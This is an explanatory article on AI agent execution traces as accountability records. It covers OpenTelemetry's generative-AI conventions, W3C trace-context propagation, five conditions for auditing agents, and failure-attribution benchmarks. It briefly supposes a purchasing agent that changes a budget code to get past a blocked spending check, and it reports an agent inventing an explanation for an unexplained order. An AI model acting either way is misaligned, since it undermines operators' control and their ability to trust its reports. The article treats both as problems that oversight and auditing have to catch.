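# Execution traces of AI agents and their use as accountability records

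## What an execution trace is and what a dispute asks of it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by acting on other software, for instance by searching a database or placing an order. An execution trace is the ordered record of one run of an agent, made up of each call to the model or to a tool, with its inputs and results. Software engineers keep traces to find faults in their own systems. Now that agents buy goods, change databases and send messages for their owners, people outside the engineering team also want traces, to establish what an agent did and who is responsible for it. An accountability record is one that someone other than its maker can use to settle those questions.

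### How a run leaves a trace

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a developer conference in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). The loop determines where the record comes from. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools and the form of input each one accepts. The model replies with text or with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application, not the model, runs the operation and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The model then requests another tool or finishes.

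Every turn of the loop therefore passes through software that can record it, and the organisation that runs this software, the operator, usually holds the trace. The model receives only a tool's description and result, not its code. Likewise, a trace of the loop can contain what the agent requested and what the tool returned, but not what the tool did in between. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and several searches may take place before a response reaches the application. The response lists what ran and what came back, so the operator depends on Anthropic's account of those steps.

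Engineers commonly store a trace as a set of linked spans, each recording one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page from an open-source project for recording what software does, a span has a name, a start time, an end time, and identifiers for itself, its trace and its parent span. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation, while the spans beneath it cover its parts. In a purchasing agent's run, the root span might cover the task "restock this part", with a child span for each model call and each tool call. Spans can also carry attributes, such as the ID of an item added to a shopping cart. Spans from different services can join one trace if each service passes the identifiers on.

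A transcript is the full text of a run, including prompts, outputs, tool results and, where the operator keeps it, the model's reasoning. Usage of "trace" varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". The difference between a transcript and a set of spans matters in a dispute, because spans may contain only names, times and token counts, which are not enough to settle an argument about the content of an order. Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Evidence of the outcome is often in a system that the operator does not run.

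### An order for 500 units

Suppose Firm A, a manufacturer, needs 50 units of a part. Its purchasing agent orders from Firm B, the supplier, through an ordering tool that Firm C runs. Firm B ships 500 units and invoices Firm A for all of them, and Firm A refuses to pay for the extra 450. Firm A's log contains its agent's model calls and tool calls. Firm C's log contains the requests that reached its tool and the orders the tool sent on. Firm B's log starts with the order as it arrived.

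Several faults could produce this result. A stock database inside Firm A may have returned a wrong figure. The model may have written 500 instead of the 50 in its instructions. Or the agent may have requested 50, which Firm C's tool treated as 50 packs of ten. Firm B's log would look the same in all three cases, because an order for 500 arrives in each. Firm A's log could distinguish them if it includes the quantity and the other two firms believe it.

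The case is invented but plausible. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a legal commentary, reports that Walmart uses agents to replenish inventory and that agents manage about 40% of freight forwarding at the logistics company Flexport. It says manufacturers should anticipate failures such as an agent misreading duplicated demand data and placing excess purchase orders.

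*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reported in November that the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs, although his shopping list had no eggs on it. His agent had put four cartons of 18 in a cart that, by the agent's account, Smith then checked out himself. When asked why, the agent said it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread a line, but no such line existed. The model generates this kind of explanation as new text after the event. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, therefore treats an agent's account of its own reasoning as something that itself needs explaining, and gives it no weight as evidence of a cause.

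### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with its rules and can assign responsibility for a breach. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. If Firm A's software never stored the quantity, even an excellent auditor could learn nothing about the 500 units. The paper's central claim is therefore that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

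The five conditions follow from the form of the verdict an auditor has to deliver, because each part of the verdict needs its own kind of evidence. Nian and colleagues write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding of "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is the guarantee that protects the record.

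| Condition | The auditor's question | Measures proposed by Nian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of the run that falls in the gaps |
| Policy checkability | Was it permitted? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a breach and its detection |
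| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the originating person or firm; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

Suppose Firm A has a rule that its agent may place an order only after a manager has approved it. Under this rule, any one of the five conditions can fail in the 500-unit case while the other four hold.

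Action recoverability fails if the log contains the call to Firm C's tool, the manager's earlier approval, and the chain of people and programs behind the call, all under a valid signature, but omits the call's arguments. The auditor can confirm that approval came first and name everyone involved, but cannot tell whether the agent ordered 50 units or 500. Counting logged events would not reveal the problem. If reconstructing an order takes five fields (part, quantity, price, supplier and the tool's reply) and the log has only the part and supplier, coverage of actions is 1, the maximum, but the record's fidelity is 2/5.

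Suppose Firm A's spending check blocked the agent's first attempt, and the agent changed the budget code and tried again, this time with the manager's approval. If the trace describes the successful order in full but leaves out the block and the retry, the order looks like a clean purchase when it may have been a way around a control. Such gaps in lifecycle coverage are hard to spot because a missing phase looks the same as one that never took place. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and regard the measurement problem as open.

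Logging more events does not make a policy checkable if a field it requires is never recorded. Nian and colleagues consider "structural" rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields, and allow three results for each: comply, violate or undecidable. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires. Deciding the rule requires recovering all of *F* from the steps of the run that could help to decide it, taken together. If even one field in *F* is missing from every one of those steps, the rule is undecidable. Firm A's log could contain every prompt, every price and the figure of 500, but without an approval field anywhere, nobody could show from it whether the agent had kept the rule or broken it. An approval field that exists but is empty would be at least some evidence that no manager approved.

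The paper describes the result as not deep, and the result depends on how "required" is defined. If the rule required approval only for orders above 100 units, an order for 50 would comply whatever the approval field would have contained, but the missing field would leave compliance undecided for an order of 500. The result also applies to one record at a time. If Firm C's tool stored a copy of the approval, the two logs together might be enough to decide compliance when Firm A's log alone was not. The framework covers only structural rules, so it excludes "Do not order more than the business needs", which is probably closer to Firm A's actual complaint.

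It can be unclear who is responsible for an action even when the action, its context and its approval are all on record. Suppose the purchasing agent took the figure of 500 from a planning agent that an employee had started that morning. A log that lists only the purchasing agent shows what carried out the action but omits the planning agent and the employee. Even a complete chain shows everyone who passed the task along without showing whose contribution produced the error. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, makes the related point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so a record of what came before an action does not prove what supported it. Sardianos and colleagues go further and treat what happened, what caused it and who is answerable as three separate questions. Each, in their view,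 has its own standard of evidence, and regulators and courts need an answer to the last.

Even a log that satisfies everything above lacks evidence integrity if it sits in an ordinary database table that Firm A's administrators can edit. They could change 500 to 50 by deleting one character. Linked entries and digital signatures make later edits detectable, but as Nian and colleagues point out, signing a log today cannot certify that nobody altered it yesterday.

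The five conditions are only partly independent. Nian and colleagues hold that each can fail alone, but also that policy checkability depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage. Both claims fit the 500-unit case only because Firm A's rule doesn't mention quantity. Under the 100-unit rule, a log without quantities would fail both action recoverability and policy checkability. Nian and colleagues also don't formally prove that the five conditions are enough, and they have not yet fully audited any deployed system. The list works best as a set of ways a record can be inadequate for an audit.

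### Debugging, internal audit and evidence between parties

How much a failure on any of these conditions matters depends on who reads the trace and why. A developer at Firm A who is debugging an agent reads its traces to find the step where it went wrong. OpenAI's trace grading, in which developers attach scores or labels to traces, serves this purpose. The developer has no reason to falsify the record and can often run the task again if a span is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) observes that current tools for monitoring agents assume this situation, in which the operator can change the logs and a single party both produces and reads them.

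In an internal audit, the reader of the trace still works for Firm A but did not build the agent. A compliance officer needs a record of approvals, blocks and retries, which a developer might not have logged, and some assurance that colleagues have not edited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues judge that linked entries on write-once storage are enough for this. The firm's management can also order its departments to hand over whatever records they have.

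Firm B cannot give such an order. When the trace has to serve as evidence between the firms, only Firm A's log covers the steps that led its agent to the request, and Firm A has a better case for not paying for the extra 450 units if that log shows 50. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, attributes the weakness to the log coming from the same entity whose activity it describes. If an attacker has compromised the agent, the code that misbehaved also wrote the trace. An operator with something to hide can rewrite the trace before anyone else receives it. Sardianos and colleagues similarly write that "the record is produced by the suspects."

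Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt for what it observed. The proposal draws on the practice of notaries and court reporters, who produce records that carry weight because they witnessed the event and are independent of the parties. In the 500-unit case, the receiving service belongs to Firm C, which also has an interest in the outcome because its packs-of-ten conversion is one of the suspected causes. Figuera concedes that services may collude with an operator and have little incentive today to issue receipts. A receipt from Firm C would still help if Firm C signed it at the time of the order, before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Sardianos and colleagues argue that no safeguard inside one organisation can defeat a dishonest record-keeper, and that the most one can do is turn the dishonesty into a detectable inconsistency between organisations.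 If Firm A's trace had shown 50 and Firm C's receipt 500, neither would have proved who was right, but the search would have narrowed to the step between them.

Even when all parties to a dispute are honest, the evidence is split among them. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*, a commentary on disputed purchases by agents, describes a buyer, a merchant, a payment intermediary and an AI platform that may each have a plausible account but only part of the record. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties that each hold a partial trace could reach a joint verdict.

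*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a standard for a sufficient record, which it calls "agent nonrepudiation". For a chosen class of actions, such as all tool calls, the record must contain an entry for every action. No party, including the operator, may be able to deny that an action took place, change its content or move it in the sequence without a verifier detecting it. Firm A could then not disown the order, change 500 to 50 or move a late approval to before the purchase without being detected. The hard part is ensuring that every action is recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude this from the aims of their own recorder, which protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that all of them do, so a log can pass every check for tampering and still lack the disputed call.

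Few existing systems attempt any of this. Wang and colleagues found few reports of traces protected against alteration. *Right to History* (2026) treats knowing what happened and proving it to third parties as separate problems, and describes the field as having built tools for setting rules but neglected tools for producing evidence.

Access is also an obstacle. Firm A's transcript may include other suppliers' prices and instructions that it has good reason to keep private, and Firm B may need the evidence long after Firm C has shut its service down. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) proposes a small package of evidence for each event, which the parties can check without any live service, on the grounds that disputes usually concern one action. This suits Firm B, which cares about one order, but is less useful to Firm A if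 the error came from its stock database. A package about the order alone would prove that the agent requested 500 units but omit the wrong stock figure from a few steps earlier.

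## The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI agents

The most developed shared format for agent traces comes from OpenTelemetry. The project began in 2019, when two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It aimed to let a company record what its software does in one format and send the data to any monitoring product. If a field is named "model" in one library and "engine" in another, a monitoring product cannot easily compare their spans. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes "semantic conventions", which fix the names and meanings of spans and their attributes.

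Work on conventions for generative AI began in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). By May 2026, the conventions covered agents, workflows, model calls, data retrieval, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

### Spans and required fields

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies what each span covers. Its value is `retrieval` for a search of a document store or similar source, `execute_tool` for a tool call, and usually `chat` for a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds `create_agent`, for setting up an agent on a remote service, and `invoke_agent`, for running one. A later addition, `invoke_workflow`, covers a run in which fixed code directs several agents and steps.

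How much an operator can record depends on where the agent runs. If Firm A's purchasing agent runs inside Firm A's program, as agents built with the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI do, the program can create a span for every model call and tool call. If Firm A calls an agent on someone else's service, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, Firm A's span covers the request and the reply. The steps in between appear in Firm A's trace only if the service reports them. OpenTelemetry has since defined separate spans for the two cases.

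Each attribute also has a requirement level, which specifies when instrumentation (the code that creates the spans) should record it. The examples here come from the model-call span in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Level | What the instrumentation should do | Examples on a model-call span |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always record it | Operation name; provider name |
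| Conditionally Required | Record it when a stated condition holds | Requested model; conversation ID; error type |
| Recommended | Record it by default if the value is easy to obtain | Model that answered; temperature; token counts |
| Opt-In | Record it only if the user turns it on | System instructions; input messages; output messages; tool definitions |

Only two fields are required in every case, and one of them, the provider name, can be wrong. OpenTelemetry says that it reflects the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider. Several companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a span may contain `openai` when another company's model wrote the answer. This does little harm in debugging, where the field mainly tells a monitoring product which format to expect, but it would matter if Firm A blamed the model's provider for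 the 500. OpenTelemetry suggests the requested model, the answering model and the server's address as further clues to the provider's identity, but none of these is required in every case.

### What the model read and wrote

By default, a trace that follows the conventions contains no prompts, outputs or tool arguments, because these are all Opt-In. When the model requests a tool, `gen_ai.output.messages` includes the request and its arguments. On the next model call, `gen_ai.input.messages` contains the same request and the tool's result. The tool-call span also has its own Opt-In fields for the arguments and the result, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`.

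The reason is privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that both message fields are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, was more permissive. It allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn the capture off, and it gave privacy as a main reason for that switch. The default also makes debugging harder for engineers. The monitoring company OpenObserve points out that they usually have to read the prompt and the answer to fix a bad model response, though they rarely need to read the rows to fix a slow database query.

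A transcript can be incomplete even with content capture turned on. Instrumentation has to list messages in the order the application sent them to the model, which helps in reconstructing a run, but it may also let users filter or shorten them. For a retrieval span, OpenTelemetry asks that each retrieved document have at least an identifier and a relevance score. A trace could meet that requirement without including any of the document's text, and if someone edited the document afterwards, the identifier would lead an investigator to the wrong version.

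Tool definitions are the descriptions of tools that the model receives. If Firm C's ordering tool in the 500-unit case counts in packs of ten, the definition is where Firm C would have stated that, and Firm A's complaint is much stronger if it did not. OpenTelemetry advised against recording definitions by default because they can be large, but later narrowed this advice to the optional parts of each definition. Firm A would therefore have to check whether the unit of quantity was in a part that its software left out.

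### The order as a span tree

Suppose Firm A's agent checks the stock level with the `get_stock` tool and then places the order with the `place_order` tool on Firm C's MCP server. With default settings, the trace would look roughly like the tree below. The attribute names are OpenTelemetry's, the values are invented, and the tree omits most repeated fields.

```
invoke_agent purchasing-agent                  [Firm A]
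│   gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
│   gen_ai.provider.name = anthropic
│   gen_ai.agent.name = purchasing-agent
│   gen_ai.agent.version = 1.0.0
│
├── chat model-x                               [Firm A]
│       gen_ai.request.model = model-x
│       gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1840
│       gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 52
│
├── execute_tool get_stock                     [Firm A]
│       gen_ai.tool.name = get_stock
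│
├── chat model-x                               [Firm A]
│       gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1960
│       gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 71
│
├── execute_tool place_order                   [Firm A]
│   │   gen_ai.tool.name = place_order
│   │   mcp.method.name = tools/call
│   │   server.address = orders.firm-c.example
│   │
│   └── tools/call place_order                 [Firm C]
│           mcp.method.name = tools/call
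│
└── chat model-x                               [Firm A]
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

An engineer could see from this trace that the agent checked the stock before ordering, placed only one order, and finished every step without an error. The start and end times would also show any slow step. But all three suspected faults would leave the same spans in the same order, with nearly the same token counts.

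Content capture would distinguish these cases. If the result of `get_stock` was wrong, the error lies in Firm A's database. If the result was right and the arguments of `place_order` contain 500, the model made the mistake. If the arguments contain 50, Firm C may be at fault. Without the inputs, Firm A's own engineers also have a harder time finding the step that failed.

Nothing in the tree identifies the person who authorised the purchase. The agent's name, ID, version and description identify a piece of software, and the conventions list no attribute for an approval or an approver under `invoke_agent`. Firm A may add its own attribute to any span, such as `firm_a.approval_id`, but an outside auditor's software would not recognise it, and the conventions do not require Firm A to fill it in. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and still leave the rule about a manager's approval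 undecidable in the sense that Nian and colleagues define. The planning agent that supplied the figure of 500 is also missing from the tree if it ran as a separate task that morning. A shared `gen_ai.conversation.id` could link the two runs, but instrumentation is only required to record it when it is available.

The policy that applied to the order is just as hard to recover. If Firm A wrote its purchasing rules into the agent's instructions, they would appear in `gen_ai.system_instructions`, which is Opt-In. If Firm A enforces a spending limit in ordinary code, a blocked first attempt may not appear in the trace unless its engineers decided to record it, because the predefined operation names don't include such a check.

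### Runs that leave no trace

This assumes that a trace of the order exists, but operators of some busy systems keep only a sample of traces because recording every request is too expensive. *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, describes several ways to choose the sample. A system may keep one trace in 100 at random, decide whether to keep a trace after the request finishes, based on its duration or result, or leave the decision to the service that receives the request.

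Each method could lose the trace of the order for 500 units. If Firm A randomly keeps one trace in 100, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of this order. If Firms A, B and C each sampled independently at that rate, only one order in a million would leave a trace at all three. A system that keeps traces of slow or failed requests would probably discard this one too, because the order ran quickly and produced no error, and the mistake became visible only when the 500 units arrived.

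Firm A could choose its sample more carefully, but the conventions give it limited help. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. Firm A could use these to keep every call to Firm C's server, but not to keep every order above 100 units, because the quantity is not among them. The simplest remedy is to switch sampling off for any agent that can spend money. The conventions allow this, but the operator has to do it before a dispute arises.

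### How spans from different services join

The span tree above includes a span that Firm C created. To place it under Firm A's tool call, Firm C's software needs the identifiers of the trace and span that the request belongs to. One service passes these identifiers to the next as trace context. In web requests, the W3C's `traceparent` header carries them. One of the W3C's examples, `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`, has four fields.

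| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | `00` | Version of the header format |
| `trace-id` | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | 16-byte identifier of the whole trace |
| `parent-id` | `b7ad6b7169203331` | 8-byte identifier of the caller's span |
| `trace-flags` | `01` | Eight on/off flags, of which one, "sampled", has a meaning so far |

Suppose Firm A's `place_order` span has the identifier `b7ad6b7169203331`. Firm A's software sends the header with its request. Firm C's software keeps the `trace-id`, opens its own span and records Firm A's span as the parent. When Firm C passes the order on to Firm B, it sends the same `trace-id` and puts its own span's identifier in the `parent-id` field. Anyone who holds the spans of all three firms can then assemble them into one tree. A second header, `tracestate`, lets tracing products add identifiers in their own formats.

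MCP needed a small extra agreement because its messages do not always travel as web requests. Its clients put the identifiers into a message field called `_meta`. A final design document of the Model Context Protocol specifies plain `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` as the keys there, an exception to the protocol's usual rule for naming keys. According to the document, the links between spans would have broken if some developers had written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead. A software package from Docker, documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), uses the field to join the spans of an MCP client and server into a single trace.

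### Where the chain breaks between Firms A, C and B

This works well when one company runs all the services. When a request crosses into another company, W3C lets either side cut the link by "restarting" the `traceparent`, which means replacing the `trace-id` with a new one. Restarting is meant to stop outsiders from connecting several requests to the same transaction. W3C asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum and suggests that services define trust boundaries instead, for example by restarting only for authentication requests to or from external services.

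According to W3C's security section, if a receiving service continues every trace marked "sampled", an attacker could overwhelm it with tracing work, run up its bill, or forge matching trace identifiers until its monitoring data is useless. The "sampled" flag is only a recommendation from the caller, so setting it does not guarantee that anyone records the trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* recommends that services consider ignoring or cleaning trace context from sources they do not trust. It also suggests not sending context to external services, since internal identifiers might reveal details of a company's systems. *Application instrumentation recommendations*, from the monitoring company Splunk, more firmly advises against accepting trace context from clients outside the trust boundary and mentions dropping the headers at the firewall as one way to do this.

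If the three firms follow this advice, either Firm A's software strips the `traceparent` before the request leaves or Firm C's firewall discards it. Firm C's server receives no header, so it creates a new `trace-id`, as W3C prescribes. The same thing happens when Firm C sends the order to Firm B. This leaves three separate traces with unrelated identifiers, and only Firm C's could show a conversion from units to packs. An order number that all three firms store would link their records more reliably than the trace context, because firewalls don't remove it.

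Even an unbroken chain would be of limited help. The header has no signature, so a matching `trace-id` doesn't prove that Firm A sent the request. W3C forbids vendors to put personal information in it, which rules out the name of the manager who approved the order. Firm A could send an approval number in the companion `baggage` header, which can carry arbitrary values, but OpenTelemetry warns that untrusted services further along may log its contents. Most importantly, W3C standardises how services pass on identifiers but not who may read the spans, so Firm B could have the correct `trace-id` for Firm A's run and still be unable to read its spans.

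### OpenInference

OpenInference, an open-source convention from the monitoring company Arize, competes with OpenTelemetry's own conventions for AI. OpenInference spans are OpenTelemetry spans with different attribute names, such as `llm.model_name` instead of `gen_ai.request.model`.

Two differences matter for accountability. OpenInference captures inputs and outputs unless users switch this off, so a default trace is more useful in a dispute about quantity but copies more private text into the monitoring system. It also has a span kind for guardrails, the checks that can block an agent's action, so a trace could record the check on Firm A's spending limit as a guardrail span. Arize's *Tracing For MCP Client Server Applications* (2025) announced software for passing trace context between MCP clients and servers in April 2025, before OpenTelemetry added its MCP conventions in version 1.39,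 released in 2026. If Firm A uses one vocabulary and Firm C the other, someone has to translate the records before anyone can compare them.

### Still in development

In copies from April 2026, OpenTelemetry's own pages mark its generative-AI conventions for both model calls and agents "Development". Every field that starts with `gen_ai` has the same label in the attribute tables, and *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says its transition plan will be updated before anything is marked stable. Secondary sources disagree on whether the conventions were stabilised in 2026, and OpenObserve wrongly lists core attributes, such as the requested model, as Stable or Release Candidate. The confusion may have arisen because a few general fields that the conventions borrow, including the error type and the server's address, are marked Stable.

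The conventions then moved to a new repository, which the catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. By June the old page had become a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that directs readers there. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the repository still labelled the conventions Development and had no official release as of 21 August.

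Changes to the conventions affect anyone who wants to use a trace as evidence. In version 1.37, OpenTelemetry replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing monitoring, it said that instrumentation following version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless the user sets the option `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Two firms with up-to-date software can therefore record the same fact under different names. A firm that has to keep its logs for years, as some laws require, also needs to record which version of the conventions they follow.

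### Traces built for debugging

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how far other agent documentation shares these gaps. They reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that does more than answer in text, and to give enough detail to assess at least two functions. One researcher then coded each function as clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent.

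| Function | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

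Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve "debugging before answerability". A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, or who can retract it. They distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority behind it and to a procedure for questioning it. Only one document gave a clear way to challenge an action, and it was a general framework for contestable AI, not a description of a working agent.

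The pattern held among the research papers and the other sources separately. A word search found terms about tools and traces at a mean rate of 0.49 and terms about checkpoints, repair and appeal at 0.11. The word search is weaker support than the coding, because a document can mention rollback without providing it.

The size of the gap depends on a strict standard. A checkpoint counted as clearly present only if the document placed it before a consequential action, and a general mention of human review counted as "partial". Including partial mentions, traces appear in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46, repair in 40 and a way to challenge in 29. The order stays the same, but the gap is smaller than 37 against 1. The selection of documents may also have widened the gap, because each had to describe at least one mechanism through which the system acts, and tools are the most obvious one.

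Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge other limits. They report no second coder, so it is unknown how far another reader would agree with the labels. They chose the documents for their detail about how agents run, not as a representative sample, and most come from researchers with no reason to describe a complaints process. The counts also cover only public documents, so they may miss internal approvals that companies have never described.

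### The case for the standard

Many of these gaps follow from the purpose of the conventions. W3C describes distributed tracing as a way to follow, analyse and debug a transaction across software components. An operations team wants to know which call was slow, what it cost and why it failed. A default OpenTelemetry trace provides most of that information without copying customers' messages into a system that many engineers can read. Shi and DiFranzo would not want Firm A to record everything either, because they argue that exhaustive logs can increase surveillance of workers and users without giving an affected person any means of correction. They prefer limited views for different readers, all tied to the same action identifier.

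Any format for evidence also needs a shared vocabulary first. Firm A and Firm B cannot usefully disagree about a tool call until they agree on what a record of one contains, and a signature on a field is of little use if they read the field differently. Wang calls the conventions a shared vocabulary but not yet a finished universal schema, which seems fair. Adding a standard field for an approval or a policy version would be a modest change to them, but protecting records from tampering by whoever keeps them would be a much larger one, which designers of signed records have taken on.

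Firm A could already do much better than the defaults by turning on content capture for its purchasing agent, keeping the trace of every run, and recording the approval and the order number in custom fields. That would probably be enough for Firm A's own engineers, though Firm B would still have to trust Firm A's copy.

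## TraceElephant and other tests of finding the failed step from a trace

Researchers have measured how much a trace helps in finding where a run went wrong, a task they call failure attribution. Given the trace of a failed run, a method has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is roughly the point at which the run could no longer recover. Each method gets separate scores for agents and steps, based on the share of runs in which its answer matches a label chosen by human experts. The step score is usually much lower, because a run with four agents may have fifty steps.

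### Who&When

Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues established the task in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs. Captain-Agent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the logs. Magentic-One, in which one agent directs a fixed team, produced the other 58. The agents were mostly working on research questions that take web searches and several steps of reasoning to answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o reading each log in a single prompt as 51% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and only 12.5% to 13.5% for identifying the failed step.

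The logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read, including its instructions and the earlier messages as it saw them. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases a developer could not reliably find the failed step from such a log. They re-ran the original system for one of these cases to recover the inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. A default OpenTelemetry trace omits the outputs as well as the inputs.

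### What TraceElephant records

Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark to test attribution with all the information a developer would normally have. They collected 380 runs from three systems and kept the 220 that failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. A relay between each system and its language model logged every request and response without changing the agents.

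For each step, the trace gives the agent's name, its complete input and its output. If the agent called a tool, the trace also records the tool's name, arguments, result and status. Metadata for the whole run covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. Each trace comes with a copy of the system that researchers can rerun.

The default method in the tests is an agent that uses GPT-4o. It can list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. It also receives the correct answer to the original task or, for the software bugs, the test results. Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of the trace to see which ones mattered.

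| What the method could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

The unrounded scores for the full trace are 65.9% and 30.3%. The bottom row roughly matches what a Who&When log contains. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when it read everything in a single prompt. Its agent score fell from 62% to 51% and its step score from 28% to 16%, close to the published Who&When results.

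Chen and colleagues summarise the table as a 76% improvement for steps and a 22% improvement for agents. These are relative gains, from 17% to 30% for steps and from 54% to 66% for agents. In percentage points the gains are 13 and 12, so their conclusion that the step score is more sensitive to missing information holds only relative to its low starting point. In one place they also call the two figures an "accuracy drop", but losing the extra information lowers accuracy by 43% for steps and 18% for agents. The full trace let the method find the right step in about 67 of the 220 runs instead of about 37.

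Rerunning the system raised the scores slightly more. In this version, the method proposes up to three suspect steps, replays the run as far as each one, changes the input to steer the agent around the suspected mistake, and checks the next three steps. The step score rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about six runs, and the agent score rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method doesn't continue each replay to the end because Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the design of the system, so even a correct repair might not make the task succeed. It therefore tests whether a correction helps locally, but not how much the step contributed to the final outcome.

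Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where most failures begin early. The method located 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often causes no visible problem until a later step fails. A wrong stock figure at the start of Firm A's run would be such a mistake.

Newer models also need the content. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of the TraceElephant traces to five models: Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs, but never found it when a placeholder replaced the content. Zhu and Pu had cut each logged request to 3,000 characters, which may explain why even the best score is below the 30% that GPT-4o reached.

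They also generated 312 artificial runs, 216 of them with one planted error, and showed the models only the fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models detected almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they located the origin of the error at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all their answers named the later step where the error took visible effect. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each located the origin in 97.2% of these runs, so the restricted view had limited them, not a lack of ability.

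### Which step counts as decisive

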